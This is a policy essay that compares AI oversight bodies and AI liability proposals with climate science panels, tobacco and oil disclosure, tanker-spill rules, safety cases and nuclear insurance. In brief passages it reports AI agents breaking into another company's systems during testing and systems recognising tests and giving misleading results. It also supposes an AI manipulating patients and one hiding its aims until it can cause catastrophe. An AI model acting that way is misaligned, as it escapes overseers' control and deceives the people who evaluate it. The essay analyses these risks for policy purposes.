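The IPCC's clearest influence has been on the goals governments set. Its first report, in 1990, informed the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention. Its 2018 report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Britain wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law the next year, on the advice of a committee that drew on the report, and many other countries adopted similar targets. But the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the 2018 climate conference "welcome" the report. The science also did not change the cost of meeting the targets, and global emissions remain near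 their record.

### The panels for AI

Two bodies now do something similar for AI. One is the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The full edition brought together 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the UN, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Two shorter updates followed in late 2025, and then the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with Britain's AI Security Institute as its secretariat. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one.

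The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from 37 countries, and two members are American. Members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

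The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief in September on an incident that summer, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. According to the press release for the brief, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel covers only non-military AI, makes no policy prescriptions and does not submit its findings for UN approval. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

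| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1988 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Experts | Hundreds of authors for each main report | 96 for the 2025 edition | 40 members |
| Part played by governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate an advisory panel | Appoint the members |
| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About one year | About one year |

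Neither AI body uses the IPCC's approval procedure, in which governments must agree to the text. This makes both bodies faster and prevents governments from striking out sentences they dislike. But governments that never agreed to the text are less committed to it and can ignore it more easily.

The American position matters more for AI than for most subjects. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to an estimate cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), so the government that has kept its distance from both bodies is also the one with the most legal power over the companies that hold the evidence. For most of the IPCC's history, American administrations took part in its work even when they rejected the treaties it informed, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would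 leave the IPCC as well.

Ressa told reporters that the July report was the moment the world could no longer claim ignorance, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The climate record suggests that this is a modest achievement, because governments have had good evidence of global warming for decades. It is also too early to credit the panel with policy changes. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on the day the panel released its September brief, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. But Finland and Norway had led that effort, and the brief can hardly have caused it.

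People may also question whether the panel's members are independent. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models. Asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, she replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her remark may be sound, and Ressa and Bengio also asked for a calmer debate. But the panel needs people with inside knowledge of frontier AI, and many people who have that knowledge work for the companies the panel assesses.

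### What oil and tobacco companies knew

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues draw on history to argue that companies often learn about a danger before the public does, and that rules for disclosing such dangers work best if lawmakers adopt them early. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.

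Tobacco is one of their examples. Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American rule, in 1966, required only a line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that wording and against stronger proposals, such as a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on packets. Lawsuits eventually exposed their internal documents. In 1998 they agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

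The evidence about oil is more precise. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) collected every known forecast of global temperature that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. It found 16 forecasts in 12 documents and compared each with the warming that followed. A forecast passed if it differed from the observed warming by no more than the margin of error.

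Ten of the 16 forecasts passed, or 63 per cent. Of the six that failed, four predicted too little warming and two too much. Some of the 16 were high and low variants of the same forecast, and when the researchers counted each set of variants once, 10 of 12 passed, or 83 per cent. On average the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. Bommasani and colleagues write that Exxon modelled warming with "63%-83% accuracy", misreading the share of forecasts that passed as a measure of how close each one came.

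A forecast with a wide margin of error passes this test more easily, so the researchers also gave each one a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one that does worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. The models that Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, 2023).

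Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions.

Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral about Exxon. But they describe their method in detail and used public temperature records, so others can check the result.

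Five of the study's 12 documents were papers in scientific journals, and independent scientists were making equally good forecasts, so the study does not show that Exxon kept the truth from the world. The public had access to the science on smoking as well. In both cases, outsiders lacked proof that the companies' own experts agreed with the industry's critics. Earlier disclosure would have made it harder for the companies to spread doubt, but nobody can show that governments would have acted sooner.

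Outsiders may find it harder to learn what AI developers know than what oil companies knew. Any laboratory with the skill could model the climate in 1982, but nobody outside an AI company can test a model it has not released or see how it behaves in internal use. In this respect, the case for disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for oil. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the tobacco and oil companies' motives, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety policies. Disclosure was still poor in 2024, when an index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

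### Lessons from energy policy

Energy researchers have drawn different lessons. An essay in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, starts with economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely climate catastrophe can justify strong action now.

Weitzman's reasoning concerns how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 each add 1 to the expected loss. A further 0.5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 adds 5, so the least likely outcome accounts for most of the total. A planner who considered only the likely outcomes would spend far too little on prevention.

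The essay applies this to AI and adds that the worst outcomes could come within years rather than decades. The probabilities are hard to find, however. Climate scientists can estimate the chance of extreme warming from physics and past climates, though with wide margins. Estimates for an AI catastrophe rest mostly on experts' judgements, which differ enormously. Without some limit on which small chances count, the same argument would justify spending heavily against any imaginable disaster, which is close to Pinker's complaint about exotic threats.

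The essay's other lessons concern public consent. Communities tend to accept oil wells and solar farms that bring them jobs and tax revenue, while local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of investment in American data centres. Alaska and Norway save part of their oil income in permanent funds, and a tax on AI could finance a similar fund. Governments could also plan for job losses, as they should for coal workers. These measures might reduce the number of people who lose out from AI policy and so oppose it, though they would not make models safer. The author also warns that Washington has left many good energy policies, including carbon prices, unused for years.

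### What differs for AI

The IPCC can work slowly because its evidence is public and lasts. Thousands of stations measure temperature, research groups share models, and anyone can compare old forecasts with later weather. *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming* (Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for three generations of the models behind IPCC reports and found that they had predicted slightly too little warming. Even this system is not fully transparent. *Changes in IPCC Scenario Assessment Emulators Between SR1.5 and AR6 Unraveled* (Nicholls, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2022) found that the IPCC's timetable for cutting emissions changed between its 2018 report and the next assessment for reasons that were intertwined and "sometimes opaque".

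Evidence on AI goes out of date much faster than evidence on climate. The UN panel's July report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer in a year, and their length would double at least twelve times during a cycle as long as the IPCC's last one. Both AI bodies have responded by publishing short updates between their main reports, and the UN panel's September brief came out about two months after the incident it examined. But quick updates help only if there is evidence to assess, and most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

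Mandatory disclosure is meant to fill that gap. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, three months after the California report. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, describe those assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

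One objection to such laws is that published details can help attackers or rivals. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies could give some information only to a government agency or an approved auditor. A more serious problem is that a company can disclose only what it has chosen to find out. Exxon's forecasts survived because its scientists made them and wrote them down. A company that expects lawyers to read its findings may run fewer tests, or choose ones it expects to pass. SB 53 requires developers to publish their approach but largely lets them choose which tests to run.

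This is the main argument for outside evaluators, whom Bommasani and colleagues also recommend. They want legal protection for independent researchers who test models, and disclosure by developers of how much time and access outside testers had and who paid them. But according to the UN panel, leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. Climate scientists never had this problem, because the climate doesn't change its behaviour when it is measured. An evaluator who can only question a finished model could miss behaviour that the developer's records of its training and internal use would reveal.

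## How did large oil spills from tankers become rare?

Physical inspections did much to make oil shipping cleaner, though the number of large spills began to fall before most of these checks were in place. An inspector who goes aboard a tanker can see if a tank is missing, but AI models can behave differently when they are tested.

### The record since 1970

The standard figures on tanker spills come from ITOPF, a federation of tanker owners founded in 1968. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) counts a spill as large if a tanker loses more than 700 tonnes of oil.

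| Period | Large spills per year | Tonnes of oil lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 | 319,500 |
| 1980s | 9.4 | 117,500 |
| 1990s | 7.7 | 113,400 |
| 2000s | 3.2 | 19,600 |
| 2010s | 1.8 | 16,400 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.3 | 7,000 |

Over the same period, the amount of oil that tankers carry has roughly doubled. ITOPF points out that more than 99.99 per cent of it now arrives safely. But tankers already carried well over a billion tonnes a year in the 1970s, so about 99.98 per cent arrived safely then too. The table shows what changed more clearly than these percentages do.

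The tonnage depends heavily on a few disasters. One ship, the Sanchi, accounts for about 70 per cent of the oil lost in the 2010s. ITOPF excludes spills caused by acts of war and has no reliable count of spills under 7 tonnes.

There were six large spills in 2024, the most in any year since 1997, and three in 2025. This may be chance. If the true rate were still 1.8 a year, 14 or more large spills would occur in six years about one time in five. But since 2022 hundreds of old tankers with doubtful insurance have carried oil from Russia and other countries under sanctions, which is some reason to expect a real increase.

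About two-thirds of the fall in large tanker spills between the 1970s and the 2010s had happened by the 1980s. Tankers had 32 large spills in 1979 and 4 in 1982. The oil trade shrank in those years, which must have helped, but when it later recovered, large spills did not return to their old level. Any explanation that begins with the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989 therefore misses most of the improvement.

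### Who pays after a spill

In March 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a tanker bound for Wales, struck a reef near the Isles of Scilly and lost 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil, but much of it still reached the beaches of Cornwall and Brittany. The ship belonged to a company in Bermuda, flew the Liberian flag and was on charter to an American oil firm, so it was hard to find anyone to sue. Britain had to wait until a sister ship called at Singapore to have it arrested. Britain and France eventually settled for £3 million.

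The Civil Liability Convention of 1969 made a tanker's owner liable for oil pollution even if nobody could prove negligence, up to a limit that depended on the ship's size. It also required any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo to have insurance and a certificate to prove it. A second treaty, in 1971, set up a fund to compensate victims when the owner's payment was not enough. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the fund, so they share the cost with shipowners.

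The threat of large bills under the treaties probably did not make owners much more careful, since liability was capped and insurers paid most of what fell below the cap. The certificate may have mattered more, because it gave port officials a document to check and insurers a reason to ask about a ship's condition before covering it.

The liability convention came into force in June 1975 without the United States. *Toward Compatible International and Domestic Regimes of Civil Liability for Oil Pollution* (1975) identified gaps in both treaties that Congress should fill with domestic law if it ratified them. Congress never ratified them, and the United States later created its own liability system.

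### Why captains ignored one rule and owners obeyed another

Tankers polluted the sea more through routine operations than through accidents. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell describes the practice in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). After a delivery, the crew filled some of the empty cargo tanks with seawater, as ballast to keep the ship stable, and washed out the others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port. Crude oil floats for long distances. The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) notes that early tankers had also rinsed their tanks into the sea, but mostly after carrying light oils that soon evaporated.

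Mitchell estimates that tankers discharged a million tonnes or more of oil a year in this way, about twice as much as they lost in accidents. ITOPF's figures cover only accidents.

The first treaty on the subject, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil (1954), tried to limit these discharges. Governments amended it in 1969, but the amendments did not take effect until January 1978. Meanwhile, in 1973, they negotiated a replacement, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which they strengthened in 1978. MARPOL sets three limits on discharges from a tanker's cargo tanks.

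| Limit | How a government could detect a breach | Who could prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast | Patrols by ships and aircraft | The country that detected it |
| 60 litres per mile farther out | Patrols by ships and aircraft | The country where the ship was registered |
| 1/15,000 of cargo capacity over the whole return voyage | Inspection at the loading port, where clean tanks would give the ship away | Either country |

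A tanker that can carry 150,000 tonnes has about 600 tonnes of oil left in its tanks after it unloads, and the third limit allows it to discharge 10 tonnes. The crew must keep the other 590 tonnes on board, let it separate from the water, and load the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. If every crew had done this, oil pollution from normal tanker operations would have almost disappeared.

But a captain could break the rule at night, far from land, with only his crew as witnesses. Patrol aircraft could see a slick but could not easily measure how many litres a ship had released per mile. Officials in oil-exporting countries could have checked for clean tanks, but they had little reason to, because the oil washed up on other countries' beaches. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit, according to Mitchell's figures, reported in *Is the good news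 about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996).

MARPOL's other approach was an equipment standard, a rule about what a ship must have on board. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never mixes with oil. In crude oil washing, crews clean the cargo tanks with jets of the cargo oil and pump the residue ashore with the rest of the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of these systems, and those built after 1982 needed both.

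Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. Segregated ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the residue could, in theory, give the same protection and save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The industry had supported the discharge limits for this reason. Shipping states accepted the equipment largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which were more expensive. The United States had by then replaced Britain as the leading advocate of regulation. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, notes that the United States wanted protection more strongly than Britain had, had more power to get it, and could learn from more than fifteen years of failed policy.

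Owners obeyed the equipment rules almost without exception. As Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, points out, the two sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners could save money by breaking either, so the difference in compliance must come from the design of the rules. Mitchell gives four reasons for it:

- Equipment is visible. An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has separate ballast tanks, at any time in the ship's life.
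- The penalty was large and believable. A port could detain a ship without the right equipment or papers, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine for a discharge.
- Governments needed few new institutions, because ports and private bodies already inspected ships.
- The rules prevented most violations from happening at all. A captain could dump oil on his own, but an owner who wanted a tanker without ballast tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it.

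Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in London, are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. An owner can hardly get insurance or a loan for a ship without their certificate.

One group of scholars, citing the oil rules as an example, held that countries usually keep their treaties, and that when they don't, the remedy is clearer rules and technical help, with little need for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that detaining ships was a severe punishment. They also argue that most treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, show high compliance because they require little more of governments than they would have done anyway. The equipment rules required much more, since no owner would have spent $5 million on ballast tanks voluntarily. The oil case supports Downs and colleagues on punishment, though detention would have been useless if inspectors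 had been unable to see the violation.

Equipment doesn't help much if a crew can bypass it. Ships must filter the oily water that collects in their engine rooms, and Steamship Mutual, a shipping insurer, describes American prosecutions of engineers who failed to do so. One of them allegedly used a hidden "magic pipe" to send waste overboard and showed Coast Guard inspectors a false log. A segregated ballast tank is harder to bypass because it is part of the ship's structure and works without anyone deciding to use it.

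Mitchell also warns against generalising too quickly. A treaty may succeed because it is well designed or because its problem is easy, he writes in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006). Comparing two rules within the tanker industry separates these explanations, but it can't show that equipment standards would work in an industry whose products are easier to hide or to build without help.

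### Inspection in port

By tradition, the country where a ship is registered is responsible for its safety. Owners can choose that country, and some registries compete for ships by keeping their checks lax. Ports could make up for lax registries but were reluctant to interfere with foreign ships. For a long time they detained only vessels that were plainly unsafe, according to a 1995 history in the magazine of the U.S. Coast Guard.

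After the Amoco Cadiz lost 223,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris in 1982 to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports and to share the results. Without a shared system, a bad ship that one port turns away will use the next. Seventeen Asian and Pacific countries signed a similar agreement in Tokyo in December 1993, with the long-term aim of inspecting 75 per cent of foreign ships, according to Maritime Reporter (1994).

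It is hard to say how many spills these inspections prevented. The National Research Council reported in *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) that the industry generally believed tankers trading to the United States had improved, but it found too little data to confirm this.

Private inspection has its own weakness, because shipowners choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships. In December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker that the Italian society RINA had certified, broke in two off Brittany. French courts convicted RINA, the ship's owner and manager, and the oil company Total of causing pollution.

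### The Exxon Valdez and double hulls

On 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 37,000 tonnes of oil. The captain had left the bridge, and the officer in charge failed to turn in time. Szepes, writing in a law review at the University of Manchester, cites estimates that the spill killed 250,000 seabirds and 2,800 sea otters. Exxon paid about $2 billion for the clean-up and another $1 billion to settle claims by the federal and Alaskan governments. The spill ranks 36th on ITOPF's list of the largest tanker spills, yet it led to stricter American rules than any larger spill had, partly because it happened on an American coast.

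Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The act raised the limits on a shipowner's liability and removed them for gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules. It also let states impose unlimited liability. Shipowners had to prove that they could pay up to the federal limit before their tankers could enter American waters. The mutual insurers that covered most of the world's tankers refused to guarantee payment, and in 1994 some people expected oil imports to stop. New companies began selling the guarantees instead, and tankers continued to bring oil to the United States.

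The act also required operators to have a plan for the worst spill their ship could cause, including contracts with clean-up firms. It required new tankers to have double hulls, made of two steel skins with an empty space between them, so that a rock or another ship could tear the outer skin without reaching the oil. Most single-hulled tankers had to stay out of American waters after 2010.

Other countries followed within two years. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved rules that required double hulls or a design that protected the sea equally well. The United States had reservations about allowing alternatives, as Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO Group Approves Enhanced Design Rules for Tankers* (1992) reports. After the Erika spill and a large spill off Spain in 2002, governments brought forward the date for scrapping single-hulled ships.

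The best measure of what double hulls achieved comes from *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, by Yip, Talley and Jin. The paper analyses accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, and estimates that a double hull reduces the average spill in an accident by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for tank barges. The *Double Hull Tanker Review*, from a citizens' council in Prince William Sound, notes that a second hull does not prevent the accident itself, and that spill rates were falling anyway.

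Tankers lost 95 per cent less oil in the 2010s than in the 1970s. If double hulls alone had cut every spill by the estimated 62 per cent, 38 tonnes would still have been lost for every 100 lost in the 1970s. The actual figure was 5 tonnes, so other changes must have removed most of the remaining 38. Double hulls may have helped more than the estimate suggests, because an accident in which the inner hull holds may never enter the pollution records. However, they can't explain improvements that came before them.

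In the 1970s, groundings caused more than 20 spills of over 7 tonnes each year, about 30 per cent of the total. Since 2010, they have caused roughly one every two years, or 8 per cent of the total. Satellite navigation, better radar and separate shipping lanes are likely reasons for the fall. Spills from hull failure have also become rarer, especially since the 1990s, which fits with stricter inspections and the scrapping of old ships. According to the National Research Council, after three supertankers exploded in 1969, governments began to require systems that fill the space above the oil with gas that contains too little oxygen for a fire.

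ITOPF says change within the shipping industry drove the improvement, with support from governments. That is partly true of navigation, where safer ships were also in the owners' interest. But ITOPF gives the industry too much credit for ballast tanks and double hulls, which governments imposed on owners who mostly didn't want them.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days, and a federal court later found that 3.19 million barrels of oil had reached the sea. That is about 435,000 tonnes, more than any tanker has spilled and over two and a half times what all the world's tankers lost in the 2010s. The spill is not in ITOPF's statistics, which cover only tankers.

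The rig had the required safety equipment. A blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the seabed, should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well, but the pipe had buckled off-centre and the blades failed to close properly. Before the explosion, the crew had also misread a pressure test that showed the well was not secure. It is much harder for an inspector to confirm that a blowout preventer will work in an emergency a mile under water than to confirm that the rig has one.

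The regulator was weak as well. The Minerals Management Service both collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety, so strict enforcement could reduce the revenue it was meant to collect. It had approved BP's response plan for the Gulf, which the Oil Pollution Act requires. The plan discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there, and listed as an expert a scientist who had died in 2005. After the spill, the government split up the agency and made a separate bureau responsible for safety.

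The act limited an offshore operator's liability for economic and environmental damage to $75 million, on top of the full cost of the clean-up. BP said it would not rely on the limit, and a judge later found it grossly negligent, which would have removed the limit anyway. By BP's own count in 2018, the disaster cost it about $65 billion. In 2014 the government raised the limit to about $134 million, a tiny fraction of what the spill had cost. Even without a limit, a small company would have gone bankrupt long before paying as much as BP did. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay for the harm it may cause, so liability deters it less. The same may be true of some AI developers.

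### The safety case

Britain had reformed its offshore rules two decades earlier, after a deadlier accident. On 6 July 1988 the night crew of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

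The judge Lord Cullen led the inquiry, which reported in 1990. He found that the owner's safety procedures had looked adequate on paper and that government inspections had been superficial. On his advice, Britain moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. It also began to require a safety case for every installation. In a safety case, the operator must show in writing, with evidence, that an operation is safe enough before going ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and chemical works in Britain already had to submit something similar.

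To make the case, an operator lists the ways a major accident could happen and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be. It then describes its safeguards and shows that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it was worth. If the regulator does not accept the case, the platform may not operate. The operator must revise the case when the platform or its operations change.

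Unlike an equipment standard, a safety case requires the operator to look for dangers that no official thought to write a rule about. This suits oil platforms, which are complicated and differ from one another. But officials must judge the operator's argument, which takes more skill than checking for a second hull. The American commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon recommended an approach similar to Britain's. The legal scholar Rena Steinzor opposed copying Britain, partly because the public can't normally read British safety cases and American regulators lacked the staff to examine such documents properly.

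Other critics think safety cases themselves encourage complacency. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and would find more problems if they tried to show it was dangerous. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but it had none on that scale before either, so its record since then is weak support for the policy.

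The clearest failure was the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger that destroyed the aircraft. He wanted safety cases to be shorter and to concentrate on the main risks, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would not start by assuming safety.

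## Could liability, insurance and inspection do for AI what they did for oil shipping?

Tanker owners had to pay for spills, carry insurance and let inspectors on board. Of the three, inspection probably did the most to change how owners built their ships. Several writers now want similar liability, insurance and inspection requirements for frontier AI developers.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

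Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs an AI project that has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. This would prevent an expected $3 billion of harm a year (0.3 per cent of $1 trillion), so society should want the precaution. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the precaution saves it an expected $150 million a year, and it does not pay for the precaution. The company would need to have about $333 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth its price.

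This is the judgment-proof problem that small oil drillers pose, on a larger scale. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors putting in more money. Trout was writing in mid-2025, and OpenAI's valuation has since risen from $300 billion to $852 billion in March 2026. He chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, and AI could do more damage than that. A trillion-dollar bill would exceed the net assets of every company he considered.

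American law also makes it hard to win a case against a developer that can pay. The injured person usually has to prove negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a company that runs all the standard safety tests before releasing a model, which a criminal tricks into running a huge internet scam. The company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

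Strict liability would remove one reason for AI developers to avoid investigating dangers. Under negligence law, a developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence against itself, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out. But the paper also notes that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and tend not to hold makers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold.

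Some of their other objections apply to any kind of lawsuit. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may never find out that AI was involved. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement that sets no precedent. The threat of being sued also deters companies least when they are most confident in their models, whether or not that confidence is justified.

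Weil argues that strict liability wouldn't hold back useful products, because if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and customers will be willing to pay for both. But a developer collects only part of the benefit when its model helps a scientist find a drug, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might give up projects that were worthwhile overall.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by charging companies for catastrophes that almost happened. He imagines a drug company that tells an AI system to recruit patients for a risky trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. This system revealed its fault in a case small enough for a court to handle, but a more cunning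 one might have behaved well until it could do much greater damage. Weil would have the court award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the larger risk the developer took.

In the example above, $950 billion of the harm would go unpaid. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge $9.5 billion for each near miss. If the precaution reduces near misses and catastrophes by the same proportion, the company should expect a near miss every two years without it and every five years with it. The precaution therefore saves the company about $2.85 billion a year in punitive damages, on top of the original $150 million. Its total saving now matches society's gain of $3 billion, so it takes the precaution.

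With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $95 billion, more than the company has. Weil also says punitive damages are unlikely to be enough at that ratio, though with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe they can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If they were not enough, he would consider requiring regulators to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

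Nobody knows the real ratio, and it may be lowest for the danger that worries people most, a system that hides its aims until it can succeed, because such a system produces no near misses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, objects that smaller harms which reliably accompany the uninsurable risks may be hard to find. A developer might also train its model to avoid the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits without making the large ones less likely.

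Courts would also have to put a price on very unlikely events. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of causing human extinction. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, a figure American regulators use, the damages come to $1 billion and $80 billion. Almost the whole sum depends on the one-in-a-million estimate, and an expert who persuaded the jury that it should be one in ten million would cut the bill by $72 billion. Weil thinks juries only need to be right on average. But they would see few such cases, and there is no record of human extinctions that could show whether their estimates were all too high or all too low.

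American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of harm, courts could therefore rarely award more than about $900 million in punitive damages, far below the $9.5 billion needed in the example.

### The nuclear model

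The United States divides liability for nuclear accidents differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million after a reactor accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting this system for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. They alone would be liable, which would spare victims and insurers from arguing over who else in the supply chain was at fault. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it.

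Weil objects to the cap because he thinks it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so a legal cap set well above its assets, together with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

The example supports both of them. If the company had to insure against $200 billion of liability, and its premium accurately reflected the risk, the precaution would save it $600 million a year, four times as much as before but still not enough to justify spending $1 billion. Trout later estimated that insurers could cover only about a tenth of that liability. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, he proposes that the government cover the rest and charge developers a fee based on their risk. If the fee reflected the whole $1 trillion,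 it would fall by $3 billion when the company took the precaution. But to set the fee, the government would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, as Weil's juries would.

The collective layer of nuclear insurance may be a more useful precedent, because every operator pays for an accident at anyone's plant and so has a reason to watch the others. The operators also belong to an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the utility's top executives were removed as a result. But American operators spread their $13 billion over more than 90 reactors, at about $140 million each, while five AI developers sharing the same sum would owe $2.6 billion each. The nuclear record also cannot show how much insurers contributed to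 safety, because a strict government regulator was inspecting the same plants.

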